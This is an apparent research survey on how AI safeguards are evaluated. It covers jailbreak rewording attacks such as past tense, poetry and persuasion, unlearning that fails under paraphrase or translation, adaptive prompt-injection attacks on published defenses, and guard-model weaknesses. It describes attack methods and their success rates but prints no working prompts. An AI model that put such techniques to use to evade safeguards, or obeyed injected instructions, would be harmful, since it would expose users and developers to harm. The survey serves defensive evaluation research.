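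Rewording requests in the past tense also works on image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested it on GPT-Image-2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and the older Stable Diffusion XL. A single rewording succeeded about a third of the time. Repeated revision raised the rate considerably, though the paper gives conflicting figures for the increase.

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests into verse. They sent each poem once to 25 models, three of which also judged all the answers by majority vote. The average success rate rose from 8% for the original requests to 43% for the poems, but it varied enormously between companies:

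| Company | Original request | Poem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.90% | 72.04% |
| Google | 8.86% | 65.76% |
| Meta | 8.32% | 46.51% |
| xAI | 11.88% | 34.99% |
| OpenAI | 1.76% | 8.71% |
| Anthropic | 2.11% | 5.24% |

"Universal" is too strong a word. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 1.10% of the original requests and 6.14% of the poems, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer to the poems than to the originals. Smaller models also tended to resist the poems better than larger ones from the same company. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that the smaller models may not have understood the metaphors. If so, a more capable successor could be less safe.

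Automatically rewriting the requests as poems raised the success rate by 35 percentage points. MLCommons, the industry group that wrote the requests, had tested them with purpose-built jailbreaks, which raised the rate by 20 points. The two studies judged answers differently, so the comparison is rough, but this single change of style seems to have been at least as effective as the jailbreaks.

Bisconti and colleagues also wrote 20 poems by hand, on a narrower set of topics. The poems worked 62% of the time on average, with rates of 10% on GPT-5, 45% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Writing them took skill, so they are not quite a naive attack, but they show that a low success rate for automatic rewordings can understate a model's weakness.

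The most recent results come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested three of Anthropic's models on 7,826 harmful requests. The simplest rewording attack reworded each request once, using persuasion tactics such as an appeal to authority. The most elaborate was a tree search, in which another model writes many versions of a request and develops the most promising ones. Other attacks used fixed disguises, including codes, split-up text and role-play templates. Franco counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that it was.

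| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

These rates are far below those of 2024, though the requests, rewordings and judges were all different. The old fixed tricks had almost stopped working. But progress was uneven. Fable 5.1 was much more vulnerable to persuasion than its predecessor, and one persuasive rewording worked on it almost as often as a full tree search.

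Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which could account for part of the difference. But a better attacker should have helped both attacks, and persuasion's success rate rose about eighteenfold while tree search's did not double. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size.

Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the prompts in these two attacks. Among the prompts each model answered, tree search worked about equally well on Fable 5 (9.74%) and Opus 4.8 (10.13%). Persuasion worked on only 0.69% of the prompts Fable 5 answered, compared with 9.50% for Fable 5.1, so how often the two models answered does not fully explain the difference between them.

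Simple rewording may also explain much of the tree search's success. The search ran for at most three rounds, and against both Fable models, just over half of its successes came in the first.

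## Unlearning tested by paraphrase and translation (2024 to 2026)

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it still contains, so an attacker who finds the right wording can extract it. Unlearning is supposed to remove the information from a trained model, whether that is a person's private details, the contents of a copyrighted book or knowledge useful for making weapons. Researchers usually check the result with a fixed list of questions. Some models that seemed to have lost a fact still revealed it when researchers asked in another language or script, and some unlearning methods did much worse when researchers paraphrased the questions.

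### The standard and the usual test

Yoon, Jun and No set out the strict standard in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026). Let D be the training data and F the part to be forgotten, called the forget set. The rest, R, is the retain set. Unlearning succeeds if

distance(unlearned model, model retrained from scratch on R) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance and the researcher states how to measure the distance. The unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen F.

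Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, so most researchers instead ask the model two sets of questions. It should fail the ones about F and still answer the others. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from that year and found that 82% used such a test. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of them.

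TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) has 200 invented authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 answers, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the facts enter through fine-tuning, training a comparison model that never saw the forgotten authors takes little compute. For each question, TOFU computes the ratio between the probabilities a model assigns to the correct answer and to wrong ones. A statistical test then compares these ratios for the unlearned model and the comparison model. Forget quality is the p-value of that test, and a value above 0.1 counts as a pass, meaning the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

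WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%. RMU, the method released with the benchmark, distorts a model's internal representation of hazardous material. It cut one model's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, while general knowledge fell by only a point. WMDP doesn't define a set of training data to delete, so there is no retrained model to compare with. Yoon and colleagues point out that WMDP measures whether an ability has been suppressed.

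### Small changes to the English questions

Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest attacker they thought reasonable, someone who asks ordinary English questions on the benchmark's own topic. They first joined two TOFU questions, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to decline questions about forgotten authors refused both. ECO, which uses a classifier to spot such questions, answered both correctly in one example and so revealed the forgotten name, though more often it refused both.

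They then replaced one wrong answer in the general-knowledge questions that accompany WMDP with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did slightly better than before, but the RMU model's accuracy fell by nearly 30 points on college biology and by 28 points overall. Here the change exposed damage to knowledge the model was supposed to keep, and no forgotten facts came back.

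Two further experiments tested how little a method needs to do to pass. A filter that blocked any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name scored 100% on the two smaller TOFU forget sets and 99.7% on the largest, where it missed one exchange that gave only a surname. On WMDP, the classifier in an early version of ECO separated hazardous from harmless questions perfectly when the testing software put a stock phrase before each question. The phrase contained the word "college" only for harmless questions. Without the phrase, the classifier was right 37% of the time, worse than guessing.

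None of these experiments paraphrased a question. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) paraphrased TOFU's questions, using a language model to change the wording and sentence structure but not the meaning. The paper's method, also called SAUL, raises the model's loss on the forget set to a chosen threshold, then trains the model only to preserve everything else. The table shows the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that each model answered correctly, as judged by GPT-5.1.

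| Method | Original questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| BLUR | 36.0 | 49.0 |
| PDU | 8.3 | 36.7 |
| SAUL | 1 or less | 1.5 |

The paraphrases were also harder for the model without unlearning, which makes the results for BLUR and PDU worse than they look. On paraphrased questions, BLUR answered about as many as that model did, and PDU nearly three quarters as many. Both had already leaked more than the other methods on the original questions, which was some warning. SAUL and several simpler methods leaked 2.5% or less on the paraphrases. However, the forget set had only 40 questions, and the comparison comes from SAUL's designers.

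### Facts forgotten in one language

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested translation. They used a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also written in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers accepted at least 93% of the sampled translations in every version. The unlearning method, called UNLEARN, finds the part of a model's weights that carries the targeted facts and subtracts it. Lizzo and Heck chose it because it was the only one of seven methods to pass the ordinary English test. They unlearned 10% of the authors in one language and then asked about them in the others. These are the forget-quality scores for Llama 3, where anything above 0.1 is a pass:

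| Language of the test | Before unlearning | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 × 10^−15 | 0.257 | 0.00165 |
| Spanish | 4 × 10^−13 | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 9 × 10^−17 | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 8 × 10^−12 | 0.174 | 0.0896 |
| Hindi, native script | 8 × 10^−17 | 0.0396 | 0.154 |

Unlearning in English passed everywhere except in native-script Hindi. Unlearning in Hindi passed only in native-script Hindi and narrowly failed in Hindi written in Latin letters. A developer who tested only in the language used for unlearning would have seen a pass in both cases.

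Lizzo and Heck conclude that the facts remained accessible by another route, but their scores don't measure how many. The scores are p-values, which measure how confidently a test can distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one, and damage to the unlearned model can also make the two differ. In their English comparison, a method called gradient ascent completely destroyed the model's usefulness and still got a forget quality of about 10^−22. Unlearning in Hindi also lowered Llama 3's general performance in English by about a third, so damage could explain part of the English failure.

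Lizzo and Heck acknowledge other limits. They relied on one main method, tested only five languages, and used invented facts added by fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from real facts learned in pretraining.

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, measured the remaining knowledge more directly, in 174 combinations of language and script. Let p be the average probability a model gives to the correct answers. Then

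share of access left = (p after unlearning − p retrained) / (p before unlearning − p retrained)

Zero means the model has no more access to the facts than a model never trained on them. Skow and colleagues trained each of 81 models on the facts in one language, then applied three unlearning methods in that language. They stopped each run once it had removed about 95% of the access in that language, so that no method would look better just because it ran longer. The table shows the average percentage of access removed and, in the last column, the percentage left in the worst language.

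| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| GradDiff | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

Translating only the question recovered little on average. When the answer was also in another language, more than a third of the access remained under RMU, but that access was small to begin with. Before unlearning, fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 in the language of training, by 0.47 when only the question was in another language, and by just 0.09 when both were. Results also varied widely between languages. Most of the hardest cases were languages with little training text, but they also included Russian and Chinese.

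A change of script could matter as much as a change of language. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn a fact using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 for a question in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in native script. Wording had a smaller effect. After unlearning, the model gave the correct answer to one English question with probability 0.621, and to the same request phrased as a command with probability 0.827.

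Skow and colleagues found that unlearning the facts in every language did more damage to the facts and languages the model was supposed to keep. They propose instead unlearning in a few languages, chosen because the effects are likely to spread to the rest.

How well unlearning works also depends on the language in which the model learned the facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one of five languages and scored all its answers on whether they had the right meaning. Unlearning in English cut the score from 99 to 44 for facts learned in Turkish and from 90 to 49 for facts learned in German. The score fell only from 95 to 85 for facts learned in Russian and stayed at 82 for facts learned in Chinese.

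An English test would have missed that last failure. The model scored 8 before unlearning and 3 afterward when asked in English about the facts it had learned in Chinese. But when it had learned the facts in English, it scored only 10 to 15 in the other four languages even before unlearning, so an attacker who translated the questions into those languages had little to recover.

### A filter that withstood paraphrase but not translation

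Some developers leave the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) compares two such filters on TOFU. One is a simple guard classifier trained on the English questions. The other, ICCU, sorts the forget set into topics and has a language model write a refusal rule for each. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers that reflect its meaning, then checks whether each incoming question is close to any of these topics. If it is, a language model uses the nearest rules to decide whether to refuse.

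The table shows the percentage of questions each filter refused when the forget set was 10% of the authors. The last column shows how often ICCU wrongly refused questions about the other authors.

| Questions | Guard classifier | ICCU | ICCU, wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100.0 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
| Paraphrased English | 92.0 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
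| Italian | 17.0 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

Paraphrasing and machine translation are both naive attacks that keep a question's meaning, but a tester who tried only paraphrases would have found the two filters about equally good. Testing only one translation could also have been misleading, because the classifier still caught most of the Spanish questions but few of the Italian ones, although the two languages are closely related. Pan and Wang attribute ICCU's steadier results to its embedding model, which covers many languages. ICCU also withstood two common jailbreaks, a role-play persona and an order to ignore earlier instructions.

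In Chinese, ICCU also refused more than a quarter of the harmless questions. The experiment counted only refusals. The models behind the filters had never learned the TOFU facts, so the experiment could not show how many of the questions that got through would have produced a correct answer.

### Suppression and removal

Suppressing an answer on a benchmark is easier than removing the knowledge behind it, because a benchmark is a finite list of questions and a method only has to change the model's replies to those. The name filter did this for TOFU without changing the model. Methods that do change the weights can also leave the knowledge in place. They train the model to make certain answers unlikely, and training can achieve this by changing only the last steps that turn an internal representation into words.

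Xiang and colleagues found signs of this in their own models. Unlearning had mostly altered the later layers and left the earlier ones, where different languages share representations, largely intact. Adjusting the models' activations along a single direction recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. This is strong evidence that much of the knowledge was still there, though the method isn't a naive attack because it requires access to the model's internals. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) likewise reports that hidden representations keep knowledge that no longer appears in a model's answers.

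A very low score can even mean that an unlearning method has missed the real standard, which is to behave like a model that never saw the data. Choi and colleagues tested models on facts from the Harry Potter books. The original model scored 59.4, a model retrained without the forget set still scored 28.9, and SAUL scored 0.77. A test that rewards low scores would rank SAUL above the retrained model it should match.

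Defenders of suppression say this often doesn't matter. Yoon and colleagues agree that reliably withholding content may be enough if the only danger is that users will see it, though they would not call that unlearning. For hazardous knowledge, suppression may even be the better goal, because a retrained model could still learn the same facts from other documents. It can also harm the model less. In Pan and Wang's WMDP tests, with three deletion requests in sequence, Llama 3 kept its general-knowledge score of 60.6% with the ICCU filter, while RMU reduced it to 26.4%. A developer can also withdraw a single ICCU rule without retraining.

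This defense works only if the suppression holds for the questions users can ask, and the guard classifier's suppression failed in Chinese. It also depends on users reaching the model only through the developer's service, since anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The filter would also leave a person's data stored in the model after they had asked for it to be deleted.

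## Fixed attack lists and attackers who adapt (2025 to 2026)

The guard classifier that refused every English question about the forgotten authors but few of the Chinese ones would have passed a test on the original list. Developers often test defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection on fixed lists of attacks too, or run a published attack algorithm without adjusting it to the defense. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

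In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Many of the successful inputs were plain office prose, so it is unclear whether testers need stronger attacks or just more kinds of attack.

### Twelve defenses and four ways to attack them

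The defenses fall into four groups:

- Prompting defenses change the text around the untrusted material. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a computed passage that discourages harmful answers.
- Training defenses (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- Filters (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) classify text as safe or unsafe.
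- Secret-knowledge defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the suspicious text. MELON runs an agent again with a different request and raises an alarm if it takes any of the same actions.

All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing an input, scoring the result and revising the best attempts. The gradient attack was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model got five rounds of feedback in each of 32 sessions per target, and training adjusted its weights toward whatever had worked. The model also received the part of each paper that explained the defense. In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts into eight new candidates at a time, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10. The search could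 send up to 800 queries per target. The fourth attack was a public contest for human attackers.

They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work on each defense, so the results don't rank the defenses. Against RPO, reinforcement learning succeeded on 98% of requests and the gradient attack on 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case they tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

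Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it and made the model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. With MELON protecting Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacking model had information on how the defense worked.

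### What the fixed attack had shown

Nasr and colleagues compare the success rates of two attacks on the two prompting defenses against injection: 1% for the fixed attack and more than 95% for the search attack. The 1% figure comes from running Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the fixed attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such training. Its figures are all percentages except the number of queries, which covers only successful attacks.

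| Defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 73 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 59 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 58 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 39 |

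On this model, a tester who ran the fixed attack both with and without each defense could see that Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did very little. But the attack never got past MELON or PIGuard, which made them look much stronger than they were.

PIGuard resisted best, with search success rates between 49% and 71% on the four models tested, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would stay as resistant if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

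The fixed attack in this comparison was a single template, while the search attack tried many kinds of text and learned from the results. The experiment can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of learning. Against Spotlighting, though, the median success took 14 queries, only one more than with no defense. With eight candidates per round, that is about the second round, so the search had hardly begun to adapt. A fixed list of a few dozen varied notes might therefore have exposed the weakest defenses just as well, though nobody in the study tried this.

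The successful inputs looked naive, although a strong model wrote them, and often resembled company policies, reminders or routine administrative steps. Filters have trouble with such text because one strict enough to catch it would also block many harmless messages. The search also tried other languages, encodings and poems, but at a glance Nasr and colleagues saw no strategy new to the field.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed template never worked on it, even with no defense. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise these rates, but Spotlighting seemed to help within the budget they used.

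### People against the search program

The contest had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people entered, and together they beat every challenge. They wrote injections one at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know whether a defense was in place.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors the people because many of them attacked each scenario, while the program ran only once on each. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The group's advantage may therefore come as much from the number and variety of attackers as from human skill.

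Most individual submissions failed. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. If tries were independent, an attacker would need about 6 for an even chance of success without a defense and about 173 with MELON. MELON counts as broken in this study, but it made attacks much more laborious in this scenario. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate rose from 28.8% without a defense to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Players faced the same scenario with and without the defense, so some may have reused what they had learned.

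### Retests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) retested seven of the 12 defenses on two small open models. For each defense, it compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for the adaptive attacks.

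These increases are much smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found. They may still be too large, because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the model was vulnerable in them. The fixed attacks might have succeeded more often on those 40 too. However, the fixed tests by He and colleagues included several attacks, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

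Other tests found that results depended on the type of defense and the attacker's budget. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds to try to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the maximum budget.

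Some newer defenses, such as CaMeL, control an agent's actions with rules outside the model. Nasr and colleagues did not test defenses that make the agent plan its actions before reading any untrusted text, because their attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing rule-based defenses with an attacker who knows the rules, and warns that otherwise the field could repeat its earlier mistake.

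### Stronger attacks or more kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues want developers to test each defense with strong attacks built for it, and to try breaking it by hand. They assume an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They say they weren't trying to measure how hard each defense is to break. In their view, a defense isn't secure if a day's work on a GPU cluster can break it, and a developer can't know in advance who will attack.

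Apruzzese and colleagues argue that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so the purpose of a defense is to make success expensive. Yet 27% of the 88 papers they reviewed on machine learning attacks and defenses never mentioned economics. They cite the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why the company should prioritize adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already got through. For language models, this reasoning favors defending against many cheap attacks before spending heavily on one expensive one.

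The little evidence about real injections mostly supports this. In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google reported searching Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, which hold two to three billion web pages each. The search found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI agents away and a small number of attempts at data theft, but not many advanced attacks. However, it began by looking for phrases common in known injections, so it would probably have missed the kind of office prose that worked in Nasr and colleagues' tests. It also left out most social media.

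Naive attackers may become more sophisticated. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Tailored attacks are also getting easier to write. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that ordinary AI coding assistants could read a defense's code and write attacks for it, raising attack success rates against Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defense by up to 50% to 60%.

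A tester who tries only low-effort attacks would miss attackers who study the defense, and developers would soon train against the attacks on the list. A strong search on its own can show that the defense fails, but not how many easier ways there are to break it. The search stops once it finds one input that works, and a developer who blocks that input may leave the others open. Relying on such a search can also undervalue a useful defense. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

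According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, attacks held out from training show whether a defense generalizes across a stated range of attacks, while a renewed adaptive attack shows whether the defense has changed what an attacker can exploit.

He and colleagues tried to train a defender against attacks that were both strong and varied. They noticed that an attacking model rewarded only for success tends to repeat one trick, so generating more attacks doesn't necessarily add variety. They therefore also rewarded it for using strategies unlike its earlier ones, then trained the defender on the resulting attacks. The defender also had to reason about whether each action served the user's request. In their own tests, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates were 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models.

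### When surviving a strong attack is enough

A defense that survived every possible attack would also survive naive ones, but a real test covers only the inputs its search can find. Let S be the set of inputs a search can produce and N a family of naive attacks. Surviving the search guarantees surviving N only if

- S contains all of N, and
- the search finds a successful input whenever S contains one.

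The first condition often fails because testers limit the search. Athalye and colleagues attacked each image defense only within the pixel-change limits its designers had set, which tested the designers' claims fairly but left out rotations. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that adversarial training gives real robustness only against the kinds of attack searched during training. For example, R2D2 was trained against GCG but was fooled by requests rephrased in the past tense.

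A limit on the number of messages can have the same effect. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held ordinary conversations with four defended models, with up to 30 minutes for each attempt. The six automated attacks used for comparison could send only one message per attempt. On the three models that faced both, the testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six attacks combined. The testers also succeeded on 70.4% of requests to the fourth model, Cygnet, whose developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack.

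More than nine in ten of the testers' successful attacks took more than one message. The testers were experts, so these attacks were not naive, but sending a second message is ordinary when using a chatbot. The automated attacks were also a poor guide to which defense was better. Cygnet did better against them than another defense called RR, but the testers broke Cygnet more often. Li and colleagues caution that the testers and the automated attacks worked under different conditions.

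The second condition can fail even when the search could in principle try everything. Engstrom and colleagues' gradient attack could reach any rotation within the limit but did worse than ten random tries. Searches that use a language model to write the attacks can produce almost any text, and the one that Nasr and colleagues ran did try several simple families. But it may rarely try any particular one. If each candidate has a 0.5% chance of being in a certain language, the chance that none of 200 candidates is in that language is

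(1 − 0.005)^200 ≈ 37%

Most of their searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. A search that builds on its best attempts may also move away from a simple family of attacks before testing it enough to show whether it works.

### A comparison with equal numbers of tries

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They sorted the attacks into groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries. They also sent the plain, unaltered request that many times, so that each elaborate attack had to beat simple repetition. Here are some of the success rates, in percent:

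| Attack | Queries | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings from other models | 15 | 100 | 99 | 15 | 2 |
| Plain request | 15 | 83 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| Translation into nine languages | 36 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain request | 36 | 94 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| Tree search | 80 | 75 | 78 | 36 | 17 |
| Persuasive rewording | 80 | 70 | 59 | 41 | 3 |
| Plain request | 80 | 98 | 67 | 11 | 9 |

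Vicuna, an old open model that supplied some of the GCG strings, often complies if asked enough times. Plain repetition worked better on it than either tree search or persuasion. Repetition rarely worked on Claude Sonnet 4, but GCG strings and persuasion did even worse. Translation, which had worked well in 2023, failed completely on the two newer models. Luo and Han point out that some of the plain requests that worked may no longer break the companies' rules, so some of these successes may not be failures of the safeguards.

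They then tested 15 defenses, alone and in combination. One of these, a filter that rejects text made up of unlikely words, cut the success rate of one set of computed strings on Vicuna from 93% to 1%. But when another language model reworded and disguised the requests, the success rate was 91% without the filter and 94% with it. A developer who tested only those strings would have thought the filter nearly perfect. The filter also failed to stop a long template that includes a computed string, which worked on every request whether or not the filter was used.

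A pair of small input filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, had a similar weakness that the average result hid. On Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, they reduced the success of five attacks by an average of 84.8%, but the rewording attack still worked on 57% of requests. The strongest combination that Luo and Han recommend stopped the rewording attack completely, but one other disguise still had a 16.5% success rate. The combination also refused 8% of a set of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, none of which the model had refused on its own.

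Luo and Han chose the five attacks for these tests by how well they worked on undefended models. This kept the experiment manageable but excluded translation, so they never tested the filters on translated requests, a known weak point of guard models. They acknowledge that their selection could miss attacks that work against particular defenses.

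## Guard models, repeated text and stacked safeguards (2023 to 2026)

PromptGuard and WildGuard, the two small filters that Luo and Han combined, are guard models. Developers like them because they can replace a guard without retraining the chatbot. But guards have weaknesses besides unfamiliar languages. The guard that did best on public test prompts missed most of a newly written set, and five of nine small guards classified harmful prompts differently when researchers repeated the text. Many developers stack several safeguards to cover such gaps, but this helps much less if the safeguards all miss the same requests.

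### How a guard model screens traffic

A guard model reads the user's request, the chatbot's answer or both, and estimates the probability that the text is harmful. The system blocks the text if that probability is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text, so a guard's detection rate is hard to interpret without its false alarm rate.

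Larger guards are language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Smaller ones may have fewer than 100 million parameters. Guards have to be fast because they read every message while the user waits. Most are transformers, which compare every token in a text with every other token, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Developers therefore usually train small guards on at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words. Real inputs are often much longer, because conversations grow and applications add documents. Many small guards accept these longer inputs despite little or no training on them.

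### High scores on public prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the guards. The last two columns cover all the prompts.

| Guard | Overall | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless allowed | Harmful blocked |
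|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 91.0 | 33.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 91.8 | 78.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 84.8 | 46.9 | 88.0 | 77.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 56.2 | 49.7 | 65.7 | 49.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 51.1 | 24.8 | 97.3 | 21.8 |

Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%. It judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a gap Young reports as 57.2 points.

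The two sets also differed in their share of harmless prompts. The public set included 500 of them, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were labeled as requests to refuse. This difference accounts for essentially all of LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent drop, because that guard let most prompts through and so scored better on the set with more harmless ones. Young's totals imply that it blocked 21% to 22% of the harmful public prompts and 19% to 27% of the harmful new ones. Qwen3Guard's drop was real, since it blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only 29% to 36% of the harmful new ones.

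Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and Young considers it the best at generalizing. But it was right only about half the time on either set, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

Young suggests that the guards had overfitted to the public datasets, or had even seen the test prompts in training. This is plausible for Qwen3Guard, since many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023. It is less plausible as a general explanation. The ten guards together misjudged about 55% of the prompts in two public jailbreak collections, so most of the guards had clearly not memorized the public data.

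The new prompts were also harder. The harmful requests in JailbreakBench, one of the public sources, are mostly blunt, whereas most of the new prompts looked like business or research questions. On the 28 prompts with a business framing, the guards were wrong 96.8% of the time.

Some of the new prompts may not deserve a refusal. Young's examples include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and a request from a bereaved customer to return a purchase late. The annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard model's developer could reasonably disagree with them about what to refuse.

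Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A fairer test of overfitting would use new prompts as blunt as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught those, its problem would be disguised requests rather than unfamiliar ones. Either way, a developer who chose it for its 91.0% score would have had a poor idea of how it handles requests in ordinary office language, the style that often worked in Nasr and colleagues' attacks.

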